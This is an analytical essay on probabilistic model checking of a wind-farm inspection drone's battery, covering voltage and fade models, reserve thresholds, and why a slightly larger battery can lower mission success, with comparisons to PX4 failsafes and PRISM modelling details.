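In reality the voltage falls along a curve. Zhao and colleagues approximate it with three steps: 25 volts when the state of charge is above 75%, 22 volts between 75% and 25%, and 20 volts below 25%. The charge that action $j$ uses is then

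$$C_j = \frac{E_{\text{spec}} \cdot t_j}{V_i \cdot T_k},$$

where $E_{\text{spec}}$ is the battery's specified energy (180 watt-hours), $T_k$ is how long that energy lasts at power level $k$ (half an hour in low wind), $t_j$ is the duration of the action in hours, and $V_i$ is the voltage. Dividing the energy by $T_k$ gives the power, dividing that by the voltage gives the current, and multiplying by the duration gives the charge. An inspection at high voltage uses $180 \times 0.25 / (25 \times 0.5) = 3.6$ Ah.

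| Charge used in low wind (Ah) | High voltage | Medium voltage | Low voltage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-off or landing | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Flight across one cell | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Inspection of one turbine | 3.6 | 4.0 | 4.5 |

All of these figures double in high wind, so each action has six possible figures. But an 11 Ah battery below 25% holds less than 2.75 Ah, so the drone can never carry out an inspection at low voltage. For this battery, the low-voltage column matters only for flying home and landing.

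The inspection figures fit the formula well, but the figures for shorter actions are much rougher. Since 25 volts is a quarter more than 20, no action should use more than 25% extra charge at low voltage, yet the charge listed for a take-off or landing triples. Crossing a 500-metre cell at 10 metres per second takes 50 seconds, which by the formula would use 0.23 Ah at medium voltage, not the listed 0.4 Ah. Turning and slowing down may well use more charge than the formula gives, but that would not explain the large differences between the voltage levels.

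Capacity fade lowers the battery's full capacity by 0.2% with every recharge, so after 43 recharges the 11 Ah battery holds about 10.1 Ah when full, a loss of 8%. In one run printed in the study, a 12.8 Ah battery refills to only 12.2 Ah after 22 recharges. Capacity fade and the drop in voltage also reinforce each other. The voltage steps depend on the share of the battery's reduced capacity that remains, so a faded battery drops to the next voltage after delivering less charge.

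The rate of 0.2% per cycle comes from published measurements of a much smaller battery, whose capacity fell from 1.85 to 1.55 Ah over 80 cycles. Elsewhere, Zhao and colleagues cite a loss of 20% over 1,000 cycles, a tenth of that rate. At the slower rate, the drone's battery would lose less than 1% over 43 recharges, and fade would hardly matter on this mission. Both rates have a source, so the right one depends on the battery.

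### A reserve of 30% or 25%

Before it takes off, flies to a turbine or starts an inspection, the drone predicts its state of charge at the end of the inspection from the current wind and battery voltage. If the prediction is below the reserve threshold, the drone goes back to recharge. The reserve has to cover the flight home, which the prediction doesn't include.

NASA researchers have used a threshold of 30%, which Zhao and colleagues take as their baseline. They compare it with a riskier 25% threshold for a new 11 Ah battery, modelling both in steadier and more changeable wind.

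| Reserve threshold | Chance of a wind change before each action | Probability of success | Expected time (minutes) | Expected recharges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.1 | 1 | 4,700 | 42.65 |
| 25% | 0.1 | 0.91 | 3,886 | 34.59 |
| 30% | 0.3 | 1 | 7,483 | 72.16 |
| 25% | 0.3 | 0.89 | 5,622 | 53.07 |

With a 30% reserve, the drone never runs out of battery in either wind setting, but the mission takes longer. The baseline mission needs more recharges than there are turbines, because the drone sometimes takes off in calm air, meets stronger wind and returns without inspecting anything. In changeable wind, the drone averages 73 trips for 36 inspections. Recharging accounts for 82% of the expected time in the baseline case. Each extra recharge in changeable wind adds about 94 minutes to the mission, nearly all of it spent at the charger.

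Lowering the reserve from 30% to 25% saves about eight recharges in steadier wind. For example, a drone that takes off in calm air with a full 11 Ah battery, crosses one cell and inspects a turbine has 7.0 Ah left. A second inspection would use 4.0 Ah and leave 3.0 Ah, or 27% of capacity. With a 25% reserve the drone carries on, but with a 30% reserve it goes home and recharges for 90 minutes before it can inspect the second turbine.

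Lowering the reserve by the same five points can also strand the drone. Suppose the turbine is three cells away and the wind rises just as the drone arrives with 10.0 Ah. An inspection in high wind uses 7.2 Ah and leaves 2.8 Ah, or 25.5%, so a drone with a 25% reserve goes ahead. If the wind stays high, the flight back uses 2.4 Ah, leaving 0.4 Ah for a landing that needs 0.6 Ah. A drone with a 30% reserve would have turned back with 10.0 Ah in the battery.

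About one mission in eleven fails with the 25% reserve in steadier wind. An operator who requires a success probability of 0.95 would therefore accept the 30% reserve and reject the 25% one, whichever wind setting is right. Missions with the 30% reserve appear to take 814 minutes longer on average, or nearly 14 hours, but the averages include failed missions, which end early and make the 25% reserve look somewhat faster than it is.

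### The same mission with simpler batteries

For comparison, Zhao and colleagues checked the mission with three simplified batteries. None of them loses capacity, and each always works at one voltage: high, medium or low. The consumption figures give an idea of what to expect. A trip in calm air to a corner turbine, four cells from the base, uses these amounts of charge:

| Battery model | Take-off and flight out (Ah) | Inspection (Ah) | Flight back and landing (Ah) | Total (Ah) |
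|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always high voltage | 1.3 | 3.6 | 1.3 | 6.2 |
| Always medium voltage | 1.8 | 4.0 | 1.8 | 7.6 |
| Always low voltage | 2.3 | 4.5 | 2.3 | 9.1 |
| Voltage falls with charge (new 11 Ah battery) | 1.3 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 6.7 |

The more realistic battery starts the trip at high voltage and ends it at medium, so its total lies between the totals for those two voltages. The checker's results follow the same order. The battery that always works at high voltage needs the smallest capacity to guarantee success, about 8.4 Ah, while the medium-voltage battery needs more and the low-voltage battery needs the most. The curve for the realistic battery generally lies between those for high and medium voltage. An engineer who relied on the high-voltage model could therefore buy a battery that is too small, even though the checker had reported that the mission was certain to succeed.

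Zhao and colleagues warn against running only the high- and medium-voltage models and treating their results as limits, because the realistic battery's curve has a dip that none of the simplified batteries shows. Between 12 and 13 Ah, the probability of success falls as the battery gets larger, through an interaction with the reserve rule.

The expected mission time also depends on the battery model. For capacities below 13 Ah, which the survey project suggests is the practical range, the simplified batteries give times up to 500 minutes too low or 1,500 minutes too high. Most of the mission time is spent recharging, so these errors correspond to roughly five recharges too few or 16 too many. Zhao and colleagues put the difference at one to three working days, enough to upset a wind farm's maintenance plans. A pessimistic battery model can therefore disrupt planning even if it never leads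 to a stranded drone. The differences shrink as the capacity grows, and with a very large battery all the models give the same results.

The comparison does not separate the effects of falling voltage and capacity fade, because each simplified battery leaves out both. Hand calculations suggest they are similar in size. Falling voltage adds 0.5 Ah to the corner trip compared with constant high voltage, while fade reduces the full capacity by about 0.9 Ah by the end of the baseline mission. A fourth simplified battery, with falling voltage but no fade, would have shown whether the uncertain fade rate affects the verdict.

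### What the study leaves out

The success probability accounts only for failures caused by an empty battery, because Zhao and colleagues set the probability of every other failure to zero. They mention 0.0001 as a realistic probability of failure per landing. At that rate, the baseline mission, with about 44 landings, would have a success probability of about 0.996 instead of 1. The mission in changeable wind, with 73 landings, would have one of about 0.993. Both would fail a requirement of 0.999. A more cautious reserve rule increases this risk because the drone has to land more often.

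The model has only two wind levels, and at a given level the drone uses the same power for every action, whether crossing a cell or holding its position beside a turbine. The model tracks charge by adding up the current over time, which ignores internal losses and any error in the initial estimate, so the simulated drone always has an exact reading of its charge. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the consumption figures are round estimates, and they call the whole analysis a first approximation. The fade rate is used in place of a forecast that a real battery-monitoring system would supply.

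The study calculates consumption from 180 watt-hours, but an 11 Ah battery at 22 volts stores 242, about a third more. The two figures agree if the drone still has about a quarter of its charge in reserve after its half-hour flight time. If the drone instead used its full charge in that half hour, a 15-minute inspection would use 5.5 Ah rather than 4.0. The drone could then never inspect two turbines on one charge, and an inspection in high wind would need the entire battery.

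### When a simple battery is good enough

Zhao and colleagues still prefer a simple battery model when the capacity far exceeds the mission's needs. The robot then never recharges, so fade doesn't matter, and it finishes with so much charge left that the voltage hardly drops. In the wind-farm mission, by contrast, the 36 inspections use at least 130 Ah, or about 12 full batteries, not counting flights.

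*Recharging Probably Keeps Batteries Alive* (2015) applies a version of the kinetic battery model with random loads to a small satellite, using data from its flight logs. Running out is not a serious risk with the original battery of 5,000 milliampere-hours (mAh), or with one half that size. At 1,250 mAh, the probability of an empty battery after one year is still only $1.7 \times 10^{-10}$, but halving the capacity again to 625 mAh raises it to 0.0365. The distinction between available and bound charge also matters more as the battery shrinks, so a simple model can be adequate for one battery and misleading for another half its size.

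Whether a more realistic battery changes the verdict also depends on the required bound. *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models* (2026) uses PRISM to check a mail delivery robot like RoboStar's, with a battery capacity of 20 units. One requirement is that the robot makes more than eight moves, on average, before its battery runs out. RoboStar's model gave 31.7 moves at that capacity and 25.8 at 16 units, so even a 20% fade would leave the verdict unchanged. A more realistic battery would therefore add little to the check of this requirement.

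Michael Fisher, who co-wrote the wind-farm study, later worked with Abeywickrama and colleagues on the nuclear inspection robot, which was modelled with a battery that drains at a constant rate. That mission has no recharges, so capacity fade, at least, has no time to build up during it.

### Battery forecasts and verification since 2019

Zhao and colleagues argue that verification should use battery prognostics, which forecasts a battery's charge and condition from measurements. Running both during a flight could need too much computing power, so they propose running them while the drone recharges. Computers at the base would update the battery model with the latest flight data, then check the rest of the mission again. Recharging seems to leave plenty of time for this, since PRISM took only 24 seconds to answer a query on the mail robot's 644,000-state model.

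Forecasts for this kind of drone have improved since then. *A Hybrid Probabilistic Battery Health Management Approach for Robust Inspection Drone Operations* (Alcibar, Aizpurua and colleagues, 2024) used data from real drone flights at offshore wind turbines to predict the voltage at the end of a discharge. The method combines a physical model with machine learning and gives a probability distribution instead of a single value. A modeller can turn this distribution into transition probabilities for a probabilistic model checker. The method's probabilistic accuracy was 14.8% better than the best competing method's. *A Probabilistic Physics-Aware Battery Health Management Approach for Inspection Drone Operations* (Alcibar, Aguirre and Aizpurua Unanue, 2026) develops the approach further for the same kind of inspection.

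The current full capacity, which the wind-farm model needs after each recharge, is harder to obtain. *Machine Learning-Based Battery State-of-health Prediction for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles Predictive Maintenance* (2026) describes experiments that wore out drone batteries through repeated flights of 5 to 15 minutes. Measuring the remaining capacity requires a full discharge, which damages the battery, so the experimenters measured it only after every ten flights. At the wind-farm study's fade rate, an 11 Ah battery would lose about 0.2 Ah between measurements. This loss is enough to change the drone's decision when a prediction is close to the reserve threshold, so the capacity has to be forecast between measurements.

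Verification tools still have difficulty with more detailed battery models. In *Stochastic Hybrid Automata for Power Profile Modeling in Energy Systems*, Willemsen, Remke and Hurink (2026) computed the probability that a 200 watt-hour home battery runs out before meeting a given demand. In one case the demand is 30 watts for two hours, 20 watts for about an hour, and then 30 watts for another two to five hours, with all durations in that range equally likely. If the middle stage lasts exactly an hour, a simple battery runs out when the last stage exceeds four hours, which has a probability of one third. The full calculation gives 0.34 for the simple battery model and 0.40 for a kinetic one. For a second demand, from two separate devices, the figures are 0.62 and 0.67.

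A requirement that the battery last with probability at least 0.65 would pass with the simple battery in the first case and fail with the kinetic one. Only a simulation tool, with a million runs per case, produced results for the kinetic battery. The two tools that calculate probabilities without relying on simulated runs of the whole system gave results only for the simple battery. One of them computes a safe upper limit, which was 0.76 in the second case, while the other tools found 0.62, a larger difference than the one between the two batteries.

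*Safe to Fly?*, by Taye, Coursey and colleagues, comes closer to what the wind-farm study proposed, although it uses a single forecast instead of a probabilistic model checker. Its system checks every five seconds whether a delivery drone can still complete its flight. It predicts the power needed for the rest of the route, converts this into a current, and forecasts the battery's voltage with a neural network. If the forecast falls below 18 volts at any point, the drone diverts to a landing site.

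The conversion includes an effect that the wind-farm model leaves out. A battery has an internal resistance $R$, so drawing current lowers its voltage immediately, and the lower voltage in turn requires more current. If $V_{oc}$ is the voltage without a load, the current needed for power $P$ is

$$I = \frac{V_{oc} - \sqrt{V_{oc}^2 - 4RP}}{2R}.$$

With the delivery drone's resistance of 0.05 ohms, and taking 22.8 volts and 1,200 watts as an example, the current is about 61 amperes. Dividing the power by the voltage would give only 53 amperes. The gap widens as the power rises, so doubling the power more than doubles the current. The wind-farm model only doubles consumption in high wind, so it probably underestimates that consumption slightly.

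Taye and colleagues tested their system in a simulated delivery near Dallas. Halfway through the flight, an overheating speed controller forces the drone to slow from 5 to 3 metres per second. The system then forecasts that the voltage will fall below 18 volts after about 680 seconds, so the drone diverts to the nearest of three emergency sites, the only one it can reach safely. When the researchers replaced their battery model with another type of neural network, the system would have rejected the original flight, which was feasible, and after the slowdown it would have let the drone continue towards a destination it could not safely reach.

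Both networks modelled the same route and fault, so only the battery model could change the verdict on whether the drone should continue. The reference for the correct answer was a detailed simulation of a battery that does not age, not a real flight. Taye and colleagues plan to add ageing in later work.

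## Why did a larger battery make that mission less reliable?

Between 12 and 13 Ah, a larger battery makes the wind-farm drone less likely to succeed. Zhao and colleagues explain that a drone with a slightly larger battery may attempt more on one trip and then, in rare cases such as a worn battery in high wind, have too little charge to get back. They don't calculate the battery sizes at which this effect starts and stops, but the limits below follow from their published energy-use figures.

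### One trip to a corner

Suppose the drone takes off in calm air with a full battery and flies to one of the grid's corner cells, four cells from the base. The wind rises just as it arrives, and high wind doubles the energy every action uses.

Let $C$ be the battery's current full capacity, after any fade. At high voltage, take-off uses 0.1 Ah and the flight out uses $4 \times 0.3 = 1.2$ Ah. An inspection in high wind uses $2 \times 3.6 = 7.2$ Ah, so the drone would finish it with $C - 8.5$. The 30% rule permits the inspection if

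$$\frac{C-8.5}{C} \ge 0.3, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad C \ge \frac{8.5}{0.7} \approx 12.14.$$

By the end of the inspection, the battery has dropped to medium voltage. If the wind stays high, the flight home uses 3.2 Ah and the landing, at low voltage, uses another 0.6 Ah. The whole trip then needs $8.5 + 3.8 = 12.3$ Ah. With a battery capacity from 12.14 Ah up to 12.3 Ah, the drone may start an inspection that it can't get home from.

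| Current full capacity (Ah) | Predicted charge after inspection (Ah) | Decision | Outcome if the wind stays high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.0 | 3.5 (29.2%) | Turn back | Lands with 7.9 Ah |
| 12.2 | 3.7 (30.3%) | Inspect | Reaches the base with 0.5 Ah and can't land |
| 12.3 | 3.8 (30.9%) | Inspect | Lands with nothing left |
| 12.5 | 4.0 (32.0%) | Inspect | Lands with 0.2 Ah |

(If the model treats a charge of exactly zero as a failure, the upper limit is slightly above 12.3 Ah.)

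Increasing the battery capacity from 12.0 to 12.2 Ah gives the drone 0.2 Ah more, but it also makes the drone attempt an inspection that uses 7.2 Ah. The mission is safer with the smaller battery because the drone then skips the inspection.

A slightly higher reserve threshold would close the gap. The 3.8 Ah needed to get home is 30.9% of 12.3 Ah, so with a threshold of 31% the drone would turn back whenever it couldn't complete the trip. In extra experiments by Zhao and colleagues, raising the threshold did remove the dip.

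### The published failed run

The study shows the end of one failed mission, flown by a drone whose battery held 12.8 Ah when new. After 22 recharges, the battery holds 12.2 Ah and the drone has inspected 30 of the 36 turbines. It then sets off for the corner cell at the start of the last row of its route.

| Event | Charge used, from the published costs (Ah) | Charge left in the printed run (Ah) |
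|---|---|---|
| Recharge | – | 12.2 |
| Take-off in calm air | 0.1 | 12.1 |
| Flight out in calm air | 1.2 | 10.9 |
| Inspection, after the wind has risen | 7.2 | 3.7 |
| Flight home in high wind | 3.2 | 0.5 |
| Landing in high wind | 0.6 needed | Mission fails |

The calculation matches the run at every step, and the drone fails because it is 0.1 Ah short. At the rate it was using charge, it could have saved that much by stopping the inspection about 13 seconds early. The model doesn't allow this, because an inspection is a single action that the drone either completes or never starts.

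When the battery was new, 30% of its capacity was 3.84 Ah, just enough for the worst trip home. After the battery faded to 12.2 Ah, 30% was only 3.66 Ah. The reserve rule uses the current capacity, so the reserve shrinks as the battery ages, while the distance home stays the same.

Without fade, only batteries that held between 12.14 and 12.3 Ah when new would be at risk on this trip. Fade brings larger batteries into this gap later in the mission. At 0.2% per recharge, a 12.8 Ah battery is in the gap from roughly its 20th recharge to its 26th, and a 13 Ah battery from roughly its 28th to its 34th. The failure can occur only if the drone visits a corner during that period. Its route reaches the four corners at the 1st, 6th, 31st and 36th turbines, so the capacities at risk depend on how many recharges it has needed by each corner. This probably explains why the dip covers a much wider range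 of new capacities than the gap does.

The result therefore depends on the fade rate and on how the model counts recharges. At a tenth of the fade rate used, a figure the study also cites, the 12.8 Ah battery would still hold more than 12.7 Ah after 22 recharges, and the drone would land safely. Just before the failed trip, the drone landed with 12.1 Ah in its battery, apparently after aborting a trip soon after take-off. The model counted topping up the last 0.1 Ah as a full recharge and reduced the battery's capacity by another 0.2%, though a real battery would presumably lose much less.

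Even with a battery in the gap, the drone usually gets home. It fails only if the wind rises on arrival and stays high for both the flight back and the landing. If the wind drops just before the landing, the drone needs 0.3 Ah and has 0.5 Ah. If the wind has a 0.1 chance of changing before each action, a drone already flying to the corner in calm air fails with probability $0.1 \times 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.081$.

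### Why the simplified batteries show no dip

Let $S$ be the charge the drone will have used by the end of the inspection, $H$ the charge it then needs to get home, and $r$ the reserve threshold. The rule permits the inspection from a capacity of $S/(1-r)$, and the drone can complete the trip from $S+H$. A gap exists when the first limit is lower than the second, which means

$$r < \frac{H}{S+H}.$$

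For the same corner trip, with the same change in the wind, the four battery models give these figures:

| Battery model | $S$ (Ah) | $H$ (Ah) | Inspection permitted from (Ah) | Trip possible from (Ah) | Reserve that closes the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always high voltage | 8.5 | 2.6 | 12.14 | 11.1 | 23.4% |
| Always medium voltage | 9.8 | 3.6 | 14.0 | 13.4 | 26.9% |
| Always low voltage | 11.3 | 4.6 | 16.14 | 15.9 | 28.9% |
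| Falling voltage | 8.5 | 3.8 | 12.14 | 12.3 | 30.9% |

With each simplified battery, a drone that has enough charge to pass the 30% test also has enough to get home. With the realistic battery, the drone uses less charge flying out at high voltage and more returning at lower voltages, so the return takes a larger share of the battery's capacity than with any simplified battery. The simplified models therefore can't serve as limits for the realistic one, even though the amounts of charge it uses lie between theirs.

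The simplified batteries pass only because the threshold is 30%. At 25%, the medium-voltage and low-voltage batteries would also have a gap on this trip. An engineer who compared the models at one threshold might wrongly conclude that only a battery with falling voltage can produce a dip.

Zhao and colleagues note that the drone in the printed run would have landed safely if the model had ignored fade or low voltage. Without fade, the drone would have returned to the base with 1.1 Ah instead of 0.5. At medium voltage, it would have needed only 0.4 Ah to land.

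### The 25% reserve again

The same reasoning explains how a 25% reserve can strand a drone three cells from the base when its new 11 Ah battery holds 0.2 Ah less than the trip needs. The drone has used 8.2 Ah by the end of the inspection, so the rule permits the inspection with any battery of at least $8.2/0.75 = 10.93$ Ah, but the whole trip needs 11.2 Ah. With a 30% reserve, the inspection would require at least 11.71 Ah, so the drone turns back before starting it.

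A new 11 Ah battery is just inside this gap. After four recharges, ageing has reduced its capacity to about 10.91 Ah, and the drone turns back in the same situation, which makes this trip safer.

The second cell on the route is three cells from the base. The drone has to inspect two more turbines before it visits another cell that far away, and by then the battery has left the gap. The mission therefore includes roughly one dangerous trip, near its beginning. Counting from take-off, the fatal wind sequence has a probability of $0.9 \times 0.1 \times 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.073$ in the steadier wind and $0.7 \times 0.3 \times 0.7 \times 0.7 = 0.103$ in the more changeable wind. The published failure probabilities are 0.09 and 0.11. The figures match only roughly because the drone may have to repeat the trip after abandoning a take-off, but a single early flight could account for most of the failures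 in a mission lasting several days.

### Does the dip survive better rounding?

The gap on the corner trip is only 0.16 Ah, and the study rounds its energy figures to the nearest 0.1 Ah. An error of 0.05 Ah in the energy needed to cross one cell grows to 0.4 Ah over four cells in high wind, so rounding alone could create the gap or hide it.

The published battery consumption of the shorter actions also depends on voltage more strongly than the study's formula allows. As the voltage falls from 25 to 20 volts, consumption rises by a factor of 1.67 for a flight and 3 for a take-off or landing, but the formula gives a factor of 1.25. To see how much this matters, we can treat the consumption figures at one voltage as accurate, use the formula to calculate those at the other two, and repeat the corner trip.

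| Costs treated as accurate | Inspection permitted from (Ah) | Trip possible from (Ah) | Gap (Ah) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, as published | 12.14 | 12.30 | 12.14 to 12.30 |
| High voltage | 12.14 | 11.48 | None |
| Medium voltage | 12.32 | 12.26 | None |
| Low voltage | 12.91 | 13.28 | 12.91 to 13.28 |

The gap disappears if either the high-voltage or the medium-voltage consumption figures are right, although for medium voltage the margin is only 0.06 Ah. If the low-voltage figures are right, the gap is wider and lies at larger capacities. Calculating every figure from the formula instead of using the table, with 50 seconds to cross a cell and 60 seconds to take off or land, also removes the gap, because the drone could then complete the trip with 10.66 Ah or more but wouldn't start the inspection below 11.77 Ah.

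The assumption that high wind doubles consumption has a similar effect. With the published costs, the gap on this trip disappears if high wind raises consumption by less than about 56%.

These calculations cover one trip and one change in the wind. Different energy figures could create gaps on other trips, so only a rerun of the whole model would show whether the curve still dips, and where. The checker computed the published curve correctly from the published energy figures, but the dip may not occur in the real drone.

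A modeller can include the effect of rounding in the check. *Autonomous Agent Behaviour Modelled in PRISM* (2016) models a drone that searches an arena for objects and deposits them within a time limit. The model includes both the rounded-down and rounded-up value of each duration and leaves the choice between them open. PRISM therefore gives a range for the probability of completing the mission, which is 0.6787 to 0.7610 in the first scenario. This range would not show whether the mission met a requirement of 0.7. The model has about 116 million states, a thousand times as many as the wind-farm model, and each property took 5 to 14 minutes to check.

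The same method would show whether ordinary rounding can change the wind-farm verdict, but it wouldn't cover the larger errors in the table. For example, the table gives 0.4 Ah for crossing a cell at medium voltage, where rounding the formula's result gives 0.2 or 0.3.

### A percentage is not a distance

The 30% threshold comes from NASA work with a different purpose. In *Verification of Prognostic Algorithms to Predict Remaining Flying Time*, Hogge, Bole and colleagues tested predictions for an electric aerobatic plane built at one-third scale and landed by remote control. Judging from the operators' experience and from ground tests, starting to land at 30% left enough energy for at least two missed approaches. An alarm two minutes earlier gave the pilot time to prepare. That reserve is for a plane about to land, whereas the wind-farm drone at a corner turbine must first fly 2 kilometres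 back to its base, which takes 200 seconds.

How much charge the drone needs in reserve depends on its position. For a new 11 Ah battery and a return in high wind, the published costs give these minimum levels:

| Cells from base | Charge needed to get home (Ah) | Share of capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 5% |
| 1 | 1.6 | 15% |
| 2 | 2.6 | 24% |
| 3 | 3.0 | 27% |
| 4 | 3.8 | 35% |

(The steps are uneven because a battery below 25% works at low voltage, where each cell costs more to cross.)

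On the 11 Ah battery, a 30% reserve is 3.3 Ah, which is far more than the drone needs near the base and too little at the corners. The mission still succeeds with probability 1, because the drone never finishes a corner inspection with between 3.3 and 3.8 Ah left, which would satisfy the rule but might not be enough to get home. It completes a corner inspection only in low wind, when a new battery has 6.1 Ah left afterwards, and it turns back in high wind. This result depends on the mission's particular energy use and battery capacity, so it doesn't show that 30% is enough at every distance.

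A reserve that depended on distance would also save time. In low wind, it would allow a second inspection on the same charge in the central cell and the four cells next to it. The 30% rule forbids this once the battery has faded at all. In calm weather, the distance-based reserve would avoid at least six recharges, or nine hours at the charger.

For the consumption MDPs of Blahoudek and colleagues, the algorithm provides such reserves automatically by computing a minimum safe charge level for every state. For each state, the resulting policy divides the range of charge levels into a few intervals and assigns one action to each, so it doesn't have to store an action for every level. For the wind-farm drone, each cell could have a short list of charge thresholds below which the drone turns back.

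Real drones use both kinds of rule. The open-source autopilot ArduPilot reacts when the battery's voltage or estimated remaining capacity falls below a set level, according to its *Battery Failsafe* page. Skydio, a drone manufacturer, bases one battery warning on the drone's altitude and its distance from the launch or home point, although the pilot can choose to keep flying.

PX4, another open-source autopilot, offers both rules together, according to its *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration*. The percentage rule sends the drone home at a fixed battery level. The distance-aware rule sends it home when the estimated remaining flight time falls to the time needed to return, including the descent, the landing and a safety margin. Unlike the wind-farm drone, which checks its charge only before certain actions, a drone with this rule could stop an inspection partway through.

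However, the distance-aware rule needs more information. When PX4 measures the battery itself, it calculates the remaining time from the state of charge, the capacity and the average current. If nobody has entered the capacity, the rule never triggers and gives no warning, so only the percentage rule protects the drone. A sudden rise in the wind could also be a problem, because the average current would still partly reflect the calmer flight out. A model of a drone with this rule would have to include the distance, the time estimate and the errors in that estimate.

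### Looking for the smallest safe battery

In other models, a larger battery can never do harm. *Polynomial-Time Algorithms for Multi-Agent Minimal-Capacity Planning* (Cubuktepe, Blahoudek and Topcu, 2021) presents a method for finding the lowest capacity with which a team of robots can keep visiting a set of targets without running out of energy. The method uses binary search to find the capacity needed to travel between each pair of targets. It tests the middle of the possible range, discards the half that can't contain the answer, and repeats. A range of about a thousand capacities takes around ten tests.

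Binary search works there because the program chooses a new policy for each capacity. A robot with a larger battery can always follow the policy for a smaller one and ignore the extra charge. The wind-farm drone can't do this, because its reserve rule is fixed as a percentage. If a drone with 12.2 Ah followed the decisions of one with 12.0 Ah, it would turn back at the corner and land safely.

Neither model includes the added weight of a larger battery. Cubuktepe and colleagues note that batteries make up as much as half the weight of small drones, which is one reason to look for the smallest capacity that works. In the wind-farm model, each action uses the same amount of energy whatever the battery's capacity. On a real drone, a heavier battery would increase the energy used on each flight, so extra capacity could reduce reliability even with a perfect reserve rule.

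With a fixed percentage rule, an engineer who wants the smallest reliable battery has to check capacities throughout the range, in steps small enough to find a gap that may be only 0.1 or 0.2 Ah wide. A binary search could give the wrong answer. If it tested 12.8 Ah first, it would find a success probability below 1 and discard every smaller battery, including the 11 Ah one that never fails. Because the success probability rises and falls as capacity increases, the choice of suitable sensitivity methods is also limited.

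## What changes when an uncertainty is given a probability, or left open?

The three-leg mission succeeds with probability 0.896 if the legs are independent. Suppose instead that wind makes a leg high-energy, and that the same wind conditions last for the whole mission. Then all three legs are low-energy with probability 0.8 and high-energy with probability 0.2. A robot with 4 units of energy finishes in the first case and fails in the second, so its success probability is 0.8. Each leg still has a 0.2 chance of being high-energy, and the mission still needs 3.6 units on average. Measuring the legs one at a time would therefore not reveal whether they are independent, but the mission meets a required success probability of 0.85 only if they are.

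Real wind is usually somewhere in between. In the third column below, the wind carries over from one leg to the next half the time. Otherwise, the next leg has low or high energy use with the usual probabilities.

| Battery (units) | Independent legs | Wind carries over half the time | One wind throughout | Cost of each leg left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.512 | 0.648 | 0.8 | 0 to 1 |
| 4 | 0.896 | 0.824 | 0.8 | 0 to 1 |
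| 5 | 0.992 | 0.928 | 0.8 | 0 to 1 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Lasting wind lowers the success probability for a robot with 4 or 5 units of energy but raises it for one with 3, which needs three low-energy legs in a row. Such a run is more likely when the wind lasts. Assuming that the wind on each leg is independent can therefore be optimistic or cautious, depending on the robot's energy. The assumption does make the model simpler, because a model with lasting wind needs an extra variable to record the wind.

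In the last column, the modeller gives the legs no probabilities, and the checker returns a minimum and a maximum. With 3 to 5 units, the range from 0 to 1 is correct but useless. With 6 units, the same method shows that the robot finishes in any wind, so wind data could not improve the result.

A modeller may also know that each leg is expensive with probability 0.2 but not how the legs are related. With 4 units, the mission fails if two or more legs are expensive. The average number of expensive legs is 0.6, so this can happen in at most 30% of missions, and the success probability lies between 0.7 and 1. The upper end is possible because legs can also offset each other, as when a headwind on the way out becomes a tailwind on the way back. PRISM's ordinary minimum and maximum ignore such partial knowledge, because an open choice has no probability attached. (Ranges for individual probabilities,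 which engineers can learn from data, are another option.)

### Steady wind and changeable wind

The wind in the wind-farm study has a memory of one step, because it switches with a fixed probability $p$ before each action. Since it is as likely to rise as to fall, high wind prevails half the time in the long run, whatever $p$ is. But the drone takes off only in low wind, and the chance that the wind is high $n$ actions later is

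$$\frac{1-(1-2p)^n}{2}.$$

| Actions after low wind | $p=0.1$ | $p=0.3$ | $p=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| 2 | 18% | 42% | 50% |
| 3 | 24% | 47% | 50% |
| 4 | 30% | 49% | 50% |

Zhao and colleagues call the setting with $p=0.3$ a more dynamic environment and attribute its extra recharges to the drone turning back more often. The table suggests that the drone also meets more high wind in flight, which would be a second cause. The rise from about 43 recharges to 72 therefore combines the effects of changeable wind and stronger wind. A modeller could separate them by giving the wind different probabilities of rising and falling, chosen to keep the share of high wind during flights the same in both settings.

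With $p=0.5$, the wind before each action does not depend on the wind before the previous one, as with the independent legs. This would make the most dangerous early trip with a 25% reserve look safer than in either published setting. The wind sequence that strands the drone contains one change and three steps without one, so its probability is $p(1-p)^3$. This is 0.063 for $p=0.5$, compared with 0.073 and 0.103 in the published settings. A higher $p$ makes the wind more likely to rise during the flight but less likely to stay high until the landing, and the probability of the sequence peaks at $p=0.25$.

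Choosing $p$ from weather records would be awkward because the switching probability applies to each action, and an action can be a take-off of less than a minute or a recharge of an hour and a half. Wind that changes every few hours therefore doesn't correspond to any single value of $p$.

With the 30% reserve, the value of $p$ hardly affects safety, because the mission succeeds with probability 1 in both settings. When $p$ lies strictly between 0 and 1, every finite sequence of low and high wind has a positive probability, so a success probability of 1 means that no sequence can drain the battery. This would still hold if the modeller left the wind's behaviour open, but the mission might never end, because the wind could rise after every take-off. The minimum probability of finishing would then be 0, while the minimum probability of avoiding an empty battery would be 1. With the 25% reserve,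 the minimum probability of success would be 0, in place of the published 0.91 and 0.89.

### One word at the top of the file

A modeller can turn an open choice into a probability by accident. A PRISM model usually starts with a keyword for its type, such as `dtmc` for a discrete-time Markov chain or `mdp` for a Markov decision process (MDP). If the keyword is missing, PRISM treats the model as an MDP. When the guards of several commands are true in the same state, according to PRISM's manual, the tool leaves the choice between them open in an MDP, but selects each command with equal probability in a discrete-time Markov chain.

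Suppose the three-leg model has one command for a cheap leg and another for an expensive leg, with the same guard:

```
[] legs>0 & energy>=2 -> (legs'=legs-1)&(energy'=energy-1);
[] legs>0 & energy>=2 -> (legs'=legs-1)&(energy'=energy-2);
```

If the model is declared as an `mdp` and the battery holds 4 units, the success probability ranges from 0 to 1. If it is declared as a `dtmc`, each leg has an even chance of being high-energy, and PRISM returns 0.5. If the modeller then adds a command for a second low-energy route, two of the three commands are low-energy and the result rises to 0.741, even though nobody has measured anything new.

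PRISM displays a warning when commands within one module of a Markov chain overlap like this, since the cause is often a mistake. Egolf (2024) asked about a model with no explicit probabilities in a post on PRISM's forum, *Probability queries for non-determistic transition systems*. Dave Parker, one of PRISM's developers, confirmed that the tool picks uniformly at random between overlapping commands in a single module of a discrete-time Markov chain.

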